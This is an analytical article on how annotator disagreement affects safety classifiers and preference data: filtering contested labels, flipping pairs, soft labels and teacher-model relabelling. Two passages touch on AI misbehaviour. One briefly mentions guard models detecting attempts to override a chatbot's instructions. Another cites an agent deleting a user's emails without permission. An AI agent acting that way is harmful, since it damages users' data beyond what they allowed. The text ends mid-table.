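Suppose five annotators label each comment in an invented dataset, and the developer keeps only the comments on which all five agree. If a share $q$ of readers finds a kind of comment harmful, all five votes are "harmful" with probability $q^5$ and "harmless" with probability $(1-q)^5$. Among the comments that survive, the share labelled harmful is

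$$\frac{q^5}{q^5+(1-q)^5}$$

The filter raises the odds of an objection to the fifth power. When 40% of readers object, the odds fall from 2:3 to 32:243, which lowers the share from 40% to 12%.

The table applies this to five kinds of comment, with 1,000 of each. It assumes that the classifier can tell the kinds apart but not the comments within a kind, so its score for each kind settles at the share of that kind's training labels that are harmful.

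| Kind of comment | Readers who object | Score, trained on every vote | Score, trained on majority labels | Comments with unanimous votes | Score, trained on those only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 904 | 0.00 |
| Jokes about a regional accent | 20% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 328 | 0.00 |
| Crude insults to a politician | 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 88 | 0.12 |
| Wishes that a politician falls ill | 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 88 | 0.88 |
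| Threats that name a person and a place | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 904 | 1.00 |

The classifier trained on the filtered data gives almost no comments a score in the middle of the scale. With the classifier trained on every vote, an operator who lowers the blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 also blocks the ill wishes, and lowering it to 0.2 blocks the insults and jokes too. With the filtered classifier, the operator blocks the same two kinds of comment at all three thresholds. Training on majority labels also distorts the scores, but much less.

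The 20% who object to the accent jokes may mostly be people with that accent. Of the 328 jokes that survive the filter, an expected 0.3 are labelled harmful, so the classifier's training data contains practically no record that anyone objected. Recalibrating the scores afterwards can't restore that information.

Adding annotators makes the filter stricter. With twenty votes per comment, it would discard nearly all insults and ill wishes. The classifier's boundary could then fall anywhere between accent jokes and threats and fit the remaining data equally well.

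### Tweets sorted by agreement

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini et al., 2021) tested the practical drawbacks of discarding contested examples, using English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Annotators agree on most tweets, so a random sample would have contained few contested ones. The team therefore ran five versions of a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, on 400,000 tweets and drew equal numbers on which the five were unanimous, split four to one and split three to two.

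Five US crowdworkers then labelled each tweet as offensive or not offensive. To keep careless work from looking like disagreement, the team put a test tweet with a known answer into every batch of five and threw out batches where the worker got it wrong. They also dropped every worker who was less than 70% accurate on the test tweets. This left 10,753 tweets: 3,472 on Covid-19, 3,490 on the election and 3,791 on Black Lives Matter. The workers were unanimous on about 43% of them, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%. Many of the tweets with the closest votes were rhetorical questions or made little sense without the conversation around them.

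Leonardelli and colleagues built a training set of 900 tweets for each level of annotator agreement, balanced across the three topics and the two labels. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive texts that the classifier flags). In a second experiment, they trained on two topics and tested on the third, with 600 tweets per level. They also repeated the first experiment with random labels on the tweets that had split annotators three to two.

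| Votes on the training tweets | F1, same topics | F1, new topic | F1, same topics, random labels on 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.746 | 0.719 | |
| 4–1 | 0.734 | 0.677 | |
| 3–2 | 0.639 | 0.567 | 0.505 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 0.755 | 0.732 | |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 0.728 | 0.659 | 0.657 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.684 |
| All three | 0.745 | 0.722 | 0.719 |

Tweets on which annotators split three to two made the worst training set by a wide margin, and the gap widened on a new topic. The majority labels on these tweets were still much better than random, so they carried information, but the classifiers did not benefit from it. Leaving the contested tweets out of the full set raised F1 by 0.010 on the same topics and also raised it on a new topic. When the team first trained the classifier on a larger, older dataset of abusive tweets, the gain on the same topics shrank to 0.004.

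These differences are small, and they probably overstate the effect on an ordinary dataset, because contested tweets made up a third of the full training set. When Leonardelli and colleagues projected the workers' votes back onto the 400,000 tweets, only 12% were three-to-two splits.

On contested test tweets, training on 900 contested tweets gave an F1 of 0.567, while training on 900 unanimous ones gave 0.552. It took 1,800 clearer tweets to do better, at 0.574. The team plays down this advantage of contested data and concludes that tweets with high or mild agreement make better training data in all cases.

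Discarding contested examples also reduces the share of harmful text in the data, an effect obscured by the balanced training sets. Annotators agree more readily that a text is harmless than that it is harmful. In the projection, 74% of the tweets with a majority for "not offensive" were unanimous, compared with 30% of those with a majority for "offensive". A developer who kept only unanimous tweets from an ordinary stream would cut the offensive share from 11.4% to 4.9%. The classifier would train on fewer offensive tweets, and the remaining ones would be the most blatant.

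### Polarized votes and close votes

Later work appears to make a stronger case for removing contested texts. *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language* (Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement in ratings on a scale. Annotators may spread out around a middle rating, or they may split between the two ends, and only the split counts as polarized.

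Their measure, nDFU (normalized distance from unimodality), is calculated from a bar chart of the ratings. If the chart has a single peak, the bars never rise moving outwards from the tallest. nDFU is the largest rise between neighbouring bars in that direction, divided by the height of the tallest bar. If five of ten annotators choose 1 on a five-point scale, one chooses 3 and four choose 5, the largest rise is 0.4 and the tallest bar is 0.5, so nDFU is 0.8. If the counts for ratings 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1, nDFU is 0. The measure needs a scale with at least three ordered points, so on the two-way labels in the tweet experiment it would be 0 even for a three-to-two split.

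Pavlopoulos and Likas move polarized texts out of the civil and toxic classes but keep them in the training data as a third class. At test time, they ignore the score for the third class and choose whichever of the other two classes scores higher. Compared with an ordinary two-class classifier, this method raised the average of the F1 scores for civil and toxic texts from 0.58 to 0.64 on a small dataset with 313 training texts, from 0.77 to 0.78 on Wikipedia comments, and from 0.71 to 0.72 on comments from news sites.

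Simply removing half of the training texts left performance unchanged on the two smaller datasets. This saves training time, but it suggests that the gain came from giving polarized texts their own class rather than from removing them. The tweet experiment also supports this explanation, since leaving contested tweets out altogether barely helped.

The third class also gives a rough estimate of how likely a new text is to divide readers, with an F1 of 0.46 to 0.58 for the polarized class. Leonardelli and colleagues had less success training BERT to recognise ambiguous tweets, perhaps because a three-to-two vote is a noisier sign of real division than ratings at both ends of a scale.

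Some of the polarized texts divided annotators along group lines. In one news comment, the writer called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. LGBTQ annotators rated the comment toxic, and a control group did not. Each group had only five annotators, but simply removing polarized texts would delete this kind of judgement. Pavlopoulos and Likas warn that ignoring polarized cases can reinforce existing biases.

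### The line between hateful and offensive

When a policy divides objectionable content by severity, annotators can agree that a post is objectionable but disagree about how bad it is. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, every worker chose either "hate speech" or "offensive".

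Muhumuza and colleagues treat this concentration as the main finding. It also means that at least one worker chose "normal" in the other 57.4% of disputes, so most were about whether the post was objectionable at all. For a classifier that only has to separate harmful from harmless, a split between "hate speech" and "offensive" would count as unanimous. The number of classes in the policy therefore affects which examples a filter discards.

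Discarding disputed posts would change the mix of classes. In the test set, workers disagreed on 67.9% of the posts that the majority labelled "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled "hate speech" and 35.5% of those labelled "normal". Removing all the disputed posts would reduce the share of offensive posts from 28% to 18% and raise the share of normal posts from 41% to 52%.

The team checked whether the disputes over hate speech came from careless reading. Workers had highlighted the words behind their labels, so for each pair of workers, the team divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, so workers who disagreed had evidently looked at much the same words. This makes inattention less likely, but someone who missed a joke or clicked the wrong label might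 have highlighted those words too. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three votes per post can't separate real differences from noise.

They then trained three BERT classifiers: one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one that had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to make a prediction.

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
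|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hate/offensive disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to training can recover the information that majority voting discards, and that developers should change the annotation instead, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, because they measure agreement with the same majority votes that the team considers unreliable. If 60% of potential annotators favour one label and 40% another, two separate panels of three would reach the same majority label only 54% of the time. Even a classifier that predicted the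 exact split would score poorly on such posts.

The confidence figures are more worrying for a developer. The classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 when it was wrong about these disputes, so a rule that sends low-confidence posts to human reviewers would miss many of the errors. The classifier with an output per annotator was less confident when wrong, but averaging 106 outputs tends to lower confidence whether the classifier is right or wrong. The team would also have to report this classifier's confidence when it was right to show that it was better calibrated.

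None of the three classifiers was trained without the disputed posts, so the study doesn't measure the effect of discarding them.

### How a filtered test set flatters a classifier

In the HateXplain results, dropping the disputed posts from the test set would raise the majority-label classifier's reported accuracy from 69% to 80% without any change to the classifier. It would also change which classifier looks best, because the one with an output per annotator scores slightly below the others on all posts but clearly above them on unanimous ones.

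A benchmark can contain few contested examples even when no one has deliberately removed them. Most systems entered in OffensEval 2020, a public competition on detecting offensive tweets, had an F1 above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues collected five new votes on each of 1,173 of its test tweets and found that fewer than 10% were three-to-two splits. They then scored 81 of the 85 submitted systems at each level of agreement. The average F1 was 0.915 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 on four-to-one splits and 0.656 on three-to-two splits.

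Keeping the contested texts in the test set doesn't fully solve this if each still has a single majority label. A classifier gets full credit for matching the label chosen by six of ten annotators, even though the other four would object to the decision. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed a correction that compares each prediction with what individual annotators think.

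Raw votes include slips, so they first estimate how often an annotator gives a label other than the one they would usually give. If this happens with probability $p$, an annotator who labels the same text twice will contradict themselves at a rate of $r = 2p(1-p)$, which gives

$$p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

A dataset of online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, includes 100,696 repeated labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so $p$ is 0.176. For a task with two labels, the corrected share of people who would usually choose a label is

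$$q^* = \frac{q-p}{1-2p}$$

where $q$ is the share of raw votes, and negative results count as 0. A six-to-four vote for "toxic" becomes 65% to 35%. Gordon and colleagues draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and compute the usual metrics against them. A classifier that calls this comment toxic is then right for about 65% of people instead of simply right.

A classifier built on a popular design from a Jigsaw competition had an AUROC of 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against the corrected labels, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label would be perfect on an ordinary test set, but its corrected AUROC was 0.734. Its corrected accuracy was 62.6% on a misinformation task and 99.7% on a task about the meanings of words, so the loss is specific to tasks on which people disagree.

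Gordon and colleagues call the scores of the imaginary classifier the highest that any classifier could reach. That is true of accuracy but not of AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks texts. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object could score an AUROC above 0.734, because it would place a threat that everyone objects to above an insult that six in ten people object to. The correction for slips is also only partial. On 577 comments for which the team could work out annotators' usual labels, it moved measured accuracy about a quarter of the way to the true figure.

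They object to filtering out contested examples because it hides views that users still hold, and because the classifier will still encounter similar texts in use. This objection is hard to answer when the examples are removed from the test set. A developer may have reasons to train without contested texts, such as the small gains in the tweet experiment, but those gains are weak evidence of a better classifier unless the test set still includes such texts.

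### Guard models that add hard cases

Some developers of recent guard models deliberately add close cases instead of discarding them. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence, so an operator can change the policy by changing the question.

To teach fine distinctions, the team had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text appears in training with a question about the rule it breaks, labelled "yes", and a question about the related rule, labelled "no". The model being trained can't answer both correctly just by detecting harm in general. This method produced about 4.4 million examples covering 73 narrow categories.

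These examples are borderline by design, but they are not known to be contested, because no annotators voted on them. Some of the distinctions look debatable. In one pair from the team's evaluation data, a text about kidnapping is labeled "no" for whether it describes deliberate physical harm, though many people would say that kidnapping involves such harm.

Calvi and colleagues took most of their training data from public datasets, from which they removed examples whose labels a language model classified as wrong. This removes mislabelled texts, but probably also texts on which people disagree, so the final training set contains many artificial close cases and fewer natural ones.

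Adding the generated examples raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on the team's own test of fine distinctions, which came from the same language models as the training data. On Aegis 2.0, which human annotators labeled, F1 fell slightly, from 88.5% to 87.1%. The comparison adds all the generated data at once, including new categories, new questions and many extra "yes" examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the "no" examples from related rules. Those "no" examples should mainly prevent false alarms, but precision on the team's test fell from 90.8% to 75.9%. The F1 gain there came from catching more violations, as recall rose from 46.0% to 95.0%. Precision might have fallen further without the "no" examples from related rules, but the team did not train a model without them. The team also did not test the effect of removing disputed labels.

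In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) kept hard cases through sampling. They had a language model score examples from four public safety datasets for clarity and difficulty, then drew 1,000 cases spread across the range of both scores. They rewrote each case in several formats, including conversations and records of AI agents using tools, and trained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters on them. On three benchmarks with formats or policies the model had not seen in training, F1 was on average 45 points higher than for the model they started from. On ordinary prompts and responses, F1 barely changed.

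The sampling may have contributed little to this result. Pham and colleagues report that average F1 fell by 20.5 points when they removed a loss term that trains the model to treat different formats of the same case alike. They also varied the formats, the policy data and the model size, but did not compare their 1,000 cases with 1,000 random cases or the 1,000 clearest ones. That comparison would need a test set with several human votes per text.

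## Relabelling doubtful examples

Discarding a doubtful example loses the text as well as the label. A developer who thinks the label is wrong can instead flip the preference pair or change a "harmful" safety label to "harmless". This gains more than discarding if the old label was wrong, but adds an error to the data if it was right.

### When flipping beats removal

Suppose a detector flags a group of pairs, and a share $p$ of them are truly reversed. If each correctly ordered pair counts as +1 and each reversed pair as −1, keeping the group gives an average signal of $(1-p)-p = 1-2p$. Removing the group gives 0, and flipping every pair in it gives $2p-1$.

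| Share truly reversed | Keep | Remove | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |

On a simple count of reversed pairs, removing the flagged pairs is the cautious choice but never the best one, because flipping them is better when more than half are reversed and keeping them is better when fewer than half are.

Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more sound pairs than reversed ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 pairs are reversed, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 20% of the sound ones. It flags 8 reversed pairs and 18 sound ones, so $p$, the share of flagged pairs that are reversed, is 0.31, and flipping the flagged labels does harm. If 25 of every 100 pairs were reversed, the same detector would give a $p$ of 0.57, and flipping would help slightly.

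If GPT-4's judgements were right, $p$ in the Fudan group's data was about 0.84 among the pairs with the most negative preference strength and about 0.46 among those near zero, where flipping had no benefit. A value of $p$ below one half would also explain why flipping the hardest pairs failed for Gao and colleagues.

The count treats all pairs alike, but a pair's effect on training depends on the margin. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model already favours the better response. A correctly flipped pair raises that margin with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and a wrongly flipped pair lowers it with weight $\sigma(m)$. The net push per pair is

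$$p\,\sigma(-m) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = p - \sigma(m)$$

At a margin of 0, the push is positive when $p$ is above one half. At a margin of 2, $\sigma(m)$ is 0.88, so a flipped group with $p = 0.8$ lowers the margin. Such a group helps a model whose margin is still near 0 but works against one that has already learned the right pattern from the rest of the data. Removing the flagged pairs can therefore work better than flipping them, even when most of them have reversed labels.

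Flipping is even worse for real ties, because there is no correct label to restore. If annotators picked the longer response in 50 of 100 tied pairs and the shorter one in the other 50, a detector that favours length flags the 50 pairs where the shorter response won. If the developer keeps all the pairs, the two halves cancel out. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 50 labels favouring the longer response and none favouring the shorter. Flipping them makes it 100 to none, so the data now has a preference for length that came from the detector.

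*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats ties as a separate case that should not push the model strongly in either direction. It flips pairs only partially, during training. However, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the pairs PLC-DPO corrects are no more likely to have reversed labels than pairs chosen at random.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

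Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared removal and flipping directly. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies 13 cleaning methods to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of about 81,000 pairs built around harmful prompts. Ten of the methods combine one of five detectors with either removal or flipping:

- **GPT-4o judge:** flags a pair if GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher.
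- **Reward gap:** trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs with the lowest average margin, much as the Fudan group did.
- **Unanimous committee:** flags a pair if all six of a set of public reward models prefer the rejected response.
- **Majority committee:** flags a pair if at least four of the same six do.
- **Difficulty gap:** measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response, and flags pairs where the two responses differ least.

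The other three methods only remove data. Two select prompts by topic tags, and one uses the difficulty of the chosen response.

For each version of each dataset, Yeh and Li first trained Llama-3-8B to reproduce the chosen responses and then ran DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. The table gives the average score for removal first and for flipping second.

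| Detector | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncleaned data) | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o judge | 6.113 / 5.766 | 4.189 / 3.991 | 6.928 / 5.745 | 5.657 / 5.300 |
| Reward gap | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
| Unanimous committee | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
| Majority committee | 7.287 / 7.010 | 4.253 / 4.028 | 8.478 / 3.179 | 6.834 / 5.458 |
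| Difficulty gap | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |

Removing suspect examples scored higher than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal also beat the uncleaned data 13 times, while flipping did so only three times, once by 0.005. The gap was widest for the majority committee on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removal raised the score from 6.318 to 8.478 and flipping lowered it to 3.179. On HH-RLHF, flipping the labels of the examples the same committee flagged helped almost as much as removing them.

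Yeh and Li explain the pattern by the variety of things that can be wrong with a pair. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) lists six sources of unreliable preference data:

- annotators' mistakes
- subjective questions or missing context
- different criteria, such as concise or thorough
- different thresholds for the same criterion
- two harmful responses
- two false or irrelevant responses

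Flipping the labels fixes a pair only if they were reversed. If both responses are harmful, the flipped pair still teaches the model to prefer a harmful response, and in this experiment the model also learned to reproduce that response in the first stage of training. Removing the pair avoids both problems.

They also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority committee had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data. Some had correct labels, and flipping those labels made them wrong.

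This explanation is plausible, but the results for the unanimous committee do not fully fit it. The majority committee also flags every pair that the unanimous committee flags, and a unanimous vote should be a more reliable sign of error. On HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, flipping the unanimously flagged pairs beat removing them, as the calculation above would predict. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, even removing them cut the score to 3.273, about half that of the uncleaned data, while removing the majority committee's longer list raised it. Scores from two other reward models showed the same drop and rise, so the choice of scoring model probably does not explain them. However, the results table has only one value per setting, and one bad training run could produce such a drop. The score of 3.179 is therefore weak evidence that flipping itself caused the damage.

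Yeh and Li's explanation of why committees beat a single judge is also doubtful. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to guess and keeps about half of such pairs, whereas a committee splits its votes and is more likely to remove them. But if six models each guessed independently, four or more would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the majority committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. It could remove more only if its members tended to lean the same way.

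Some of the benefit of removal may be unrelated to labels. One tag-based method keeps the roughly 6,000 prompts with the most tags and ignores which response won. It raised the score from 6.001 to 6.720 on HH-RLHF and from 6.318 to 7.034 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Better prompts could explain this, and so could having less data. None of the 13 methods selects a random subset, so the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

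### How far to trust the model judges

Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they could not measure how many of the flagged pairs were truly reversed. Instead, they inferred the quality of the cleaning from the trained models' scores, which other models assigned.

Using a reward model to judge the language model's answers favours cleaning methods that share its biases. The committee of leading reward models removes pairs whose labels conflict with its scores, so the remaining data trains the language model to write answers that such reward models score highly. The judge was not on the committee, but reward models tend to be closely related. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 reward models on a popular leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data. If the judge and the committee all overrate long answers, removing the pairs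 where a short answer won will appear to improve the data.

As a second measure, GPT-4o compared the answers of models trained on cleaned data with those of the model trained on uncleaned data, using 200 test prompts per dataset. GPT-4o was also one of the five detectors, but its own cleaning had no obvious advantage, as the majority committee did better on three of the four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o rated the model trained on the majority committee's flipped data at least as good as the uncleaned baseline on 55% of prompts, against 77% for removal. The gap in reward scores was much larger.

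The evidence for removal is much stronger than the evidence against flipping. GPT-4o agreed well with human judgements, but that comparison covered only 50 prompts from HH-RLHF and only removal with the majority committee, so it did not check the results for flipping. Yeh and Li also repeated this removal treatment with seven other training methods, and it beat uncleaned data in 26 of 28 cases. They tested flipping only with DPO on Llama-3-8B.

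### Flipping after closer checks

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI got consistent gains from flipping preference pairs, which means swapping the chosen and rejected responses. They gathered 40 million pairs, kept 26 million and discarded the rest. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. Adding flipped pairs from the discarded pool raised the average to 88.6. In an earlier test with 16 million pairs, adding flipped pairs had helped at every stage of the project.

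The second model had more training data, but quantity is an unlikely explanation because adding 12 million unchecked pairs in the same earlier test brought no improvement over the starting model.

The main difference from PrefCleanBench is that Liu and colleagues decided more carefully which labels to flip. In the first stage, people checked pairs under a detailed protocol, using search engines to verify facts and running code to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples provided as a reference. To process millions of pairs in the second stage, Liu and colleagues trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked data alone. They kept a pair only if its label matched the preference of this model and that of either the language-model judges or their best current reward model.

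In one round of experiments, filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. But human checking helped little when people had only the conversation and two responses to go on. In a separate comparison, it added 0.4 points under those conditions and 3.2 under the full protocol, which included guidelines and tools.

A stricter check should raise $p$ among the flipped pairs, as the calculation requires. The task also favours flipping, because the benchmarks test whether a reward model picks the right winner, and many of their questions involve facts, mathematics or code, where one response is wrong. Liu and colleagues' result is good evidence that flipping works on checkable errors, but it doesn't justify flipping a disputed preference between two condolence notes.

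### Relabelling safety data

Relabelling has a broader purpose in safety data than in preference data. Besides correcting mistakes, it changes labels that were right under one policy but are wrong under another. A developer who merges several public datasets gets labels made under several policies. For example, an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission may break no rule about harmful content, but its action would be unsafe under a policy for agents.

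The teams behind three recent projects relabelled on a large scale but divided the work between people and models differently.

| Project | Examples relabelled | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paved with True Intents* | 1,275 hard prompts from WildGuardMix | People | 27.5% of labels changed |
| Protect | 48,218 texts and 17,004 images | One language model, with sample checks by people | The model disagreed with about 21% of labels |
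| GuardZoo | 32,460 conversations from nine datasets | Three language models where they agreed, people where they did not | People decided 38% of labels |

*Paved with True Intents* relabelled a deliberately hard subset of WildGuardMix, so the 27.5% of labels that changed is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The team trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English data and selected prompts to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students relabelled these prompts without seeing the old labels and wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to get. Of the relabelled prompts, 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

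Many of these changes probably reflect ambiguity. On the 225 prompts with more than one student annotator, Cohen's kappa was 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, two students disagreed on roughly 22% of these prompts, so a student was only slightly more likely to contradict the old label than to contradict another student. Most prompts had a single annotator, so relabelling often replaced one person's opinion with another's. For example, an annotator labelled a request for an insult for someone with a hairy back "completely harmful", but plenty of careful people would disagree.

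To test whether the new labels were more useful, the team ran a distillation experiment in which only the annotations changed between runs. A large model wrote a justification for each label, and a smaller model learned to reproduce both. The average F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the old labels, 0.811 with the new ones, and 0.822 when the training data also included the students' descriptions of intent.

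The new labels may be a little better, but the F1 gain of 0.011 could be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for two of the team's other models extend about 0.012 either side of the average F1. The written intents added another 0.011. They also record how the annotator understood the prompt, so a reviewer can use them to tell a misreading from a disagreement about harm.

### A single teacher and a committee

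Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) left most of the relabelling in *Protect* to a *teacher*, a stronger model whose labels a smaller model learns from. They were building a guard model for toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Their manual checks suggested that many labels in public datasets were based on keywords and ignored context. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about each example, propose a label and explain it. They then reviewed samples of the proposed changes.

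Gemini changed 9,738 text labels from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 from "passed" to "failed". A good teacher would produce this pattern if keyword matching had caused many false alarms, but so would a teacher that was too lenient. Avinash and colleagues do not report how often people who looked at a changed label preferred it to the original, and that share is the $p$ in the flipping calculation. They were more careful with images, where they kept every original "failed" label whatever Gemini proposed.

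*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used models from three companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) to help label 32,460 conversations for GuardZoo. Each model judged whether a conversation was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories it fell into. All three agreed on both questions for 20,133 conversations, and their answer became the label. Trained annotators from a data company labelled the other 12,327, using the policy's definitions and examples.

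The three-model vote directs human effort to the cases where it is most likely to matter and guards against the quirks of a single model. It doesn't catch mistakes that all three models make. If each model erred on 10% of texts and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.1%. But if 3% of texts use a regional insult that none of the models recognizes, all of those texts can pass the vote with the wrong label. Mo and colleagues call the dataset human-annotated, but people decided well under half of its labels.

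The annotators also had to choose one final label for each disputed conversation. This makes the dataset consistent, but later users can't tell from the labels whether everyone found a case obvious on a second look or the team was split.

### When a teacher replaces disagreement

A teacher is useful mainly because it labels consistently, but that consistency is also the main danger on contested texts. Suppose 40% of people would call a certain kind of joke harmful, and a dataset contains 1,000 such jokes, each labelled by one person. About 400 will be labelled "harmful", and a classifier trained on all 1,000 will score such jokes near 0.4. A teacher that classifies these jokes as harmless will relabel all 400, which lowers the score to almost 0, and the developer's statistics will count the changes as 400 corrected errors.

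Discarding disputed jokes would distort the score too, but relabelling them is harder to detect. Someone might notice that a filtered dataset has too few such jokes, whereas the relabelled dataset has 1,000 of them, with perfect agreement on their labels.

The teacher's labels may also differ from the majority's. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the language-model judge leaned towards compliance.

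Teacher models also mislabel some clear cases. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts as training data for small safety classifiers. The teacher often missed personal information, even in a synthetic collection where every text contained some. It also marked about 240 prompts as safe, though they came from two collections made up entirely of harmful requests. The team added the personal information category to 1,711 texts where it was missing. For the harmful requests, they used a second model's label or the source's own where they could, and dropped the remaining 90.

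They stored these corrections separately from the teacher's labels so they could train with and without them. The corrections made little difference to overall scores, which is not very surprising, since they affected fewer than 3% of training examples and the test used one small model and one run. But overall scores can hide a systematic error that matters a great deal for one category.

### Benchmarks labelled by the teacher

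A test set can't reveal a teacher's errors if the same teacher labelled it. Suppose a teacher labels 92% of the test texts correctly and its labels are used as the answer key. A student that copies the teacher perfectly scores 100%. A competing classifier that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the teacher's, matches the key on only 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 88% of the texts, so it appears 12 points worse than the student even though it is more accurate.

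The Protect evaluation has a weakness, which is that Gemini appears to have relabelled both the training and test sets, since the totals in the relabelling statistics equal the two sets combined. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison because it had been the teacher, but Protect had the same advantage because it had learned from Gemini's labels. On attempts to override instructions, Protect reached an F1 of 96.6% for violations, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4.1. That gap may reflect both real skill and familiarity with what Gemini counts as a violation.

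GuardZoo's committee and human annotators make its labels more trustworthy, but its main test also uses the same labelling process for training and test data. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 separated safe from unsafe conversations with 70.0% accuracy before training on GuardZoo and 88.2% afterwards. It presumably became a better classifier, but it also learned the benchmark's policy, which it hadn't seen before. Mo and colleagues also tested the classifiers on two source datasets held out of training, but those texts had gone through the same relabelling, so this test can't reveal errors in the labelling process.

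da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept their teacher away from the test set altogether. They took labels for 5,761 harmful prompts from existing benchmarks and reserved 600 harmless prompts to measure false alarms. On this test, the teacher blocked only 73.6% of the harmful prompts and 4.8% of the harmless ones. Had it labelled the benchmark, it would have scored perfectly on both. One student blocked 70.8% and 3.8%, so it missed slightly more harm but raised fewer false alarms, a difference that a teacher-labelled test would have counted entirely as student error.

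Independent labels can be wrong too. The team had to translate each benchmark's categories into its own seven, and did not check the result against human judgement. For contested texts, a better test would be to collect several new votes from people who have seen neither the old label nor the teacher's. Those votes would show whether the teacher had corrected a mistake or chosen one answer where people disagree.

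## Soft labels and ties in preference learning

When ambiguous pairs are discarded or relabelled, each remaining pair still has a label that treats its winner as certain. A soft label also records how close the vote was, so the question about the landlord and the deposit, on which ten annotators split six to four, can stay in the data with a target of 0.6.

### One pair, several targets

With a soft label $p$ for the chosen response, the loss on a pair with margin $m$ is

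$$-\big[p\log\sigma(m) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Label smoothing uses the same expression but sets one $p$ for the whole dataset. A training step changes the margin $m$ in proportion to $p-\sigma(m)$. For a hard label, $p$ is 1 and this difference is positive at every margin, so the margin grows without limit. For $p = 0.6$, the difference reaches zero at $m = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and training narrows any larger margin.

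| Target for the landlord pair | Push at a margin of 0 | Push at 0.41 | Push at 2 |
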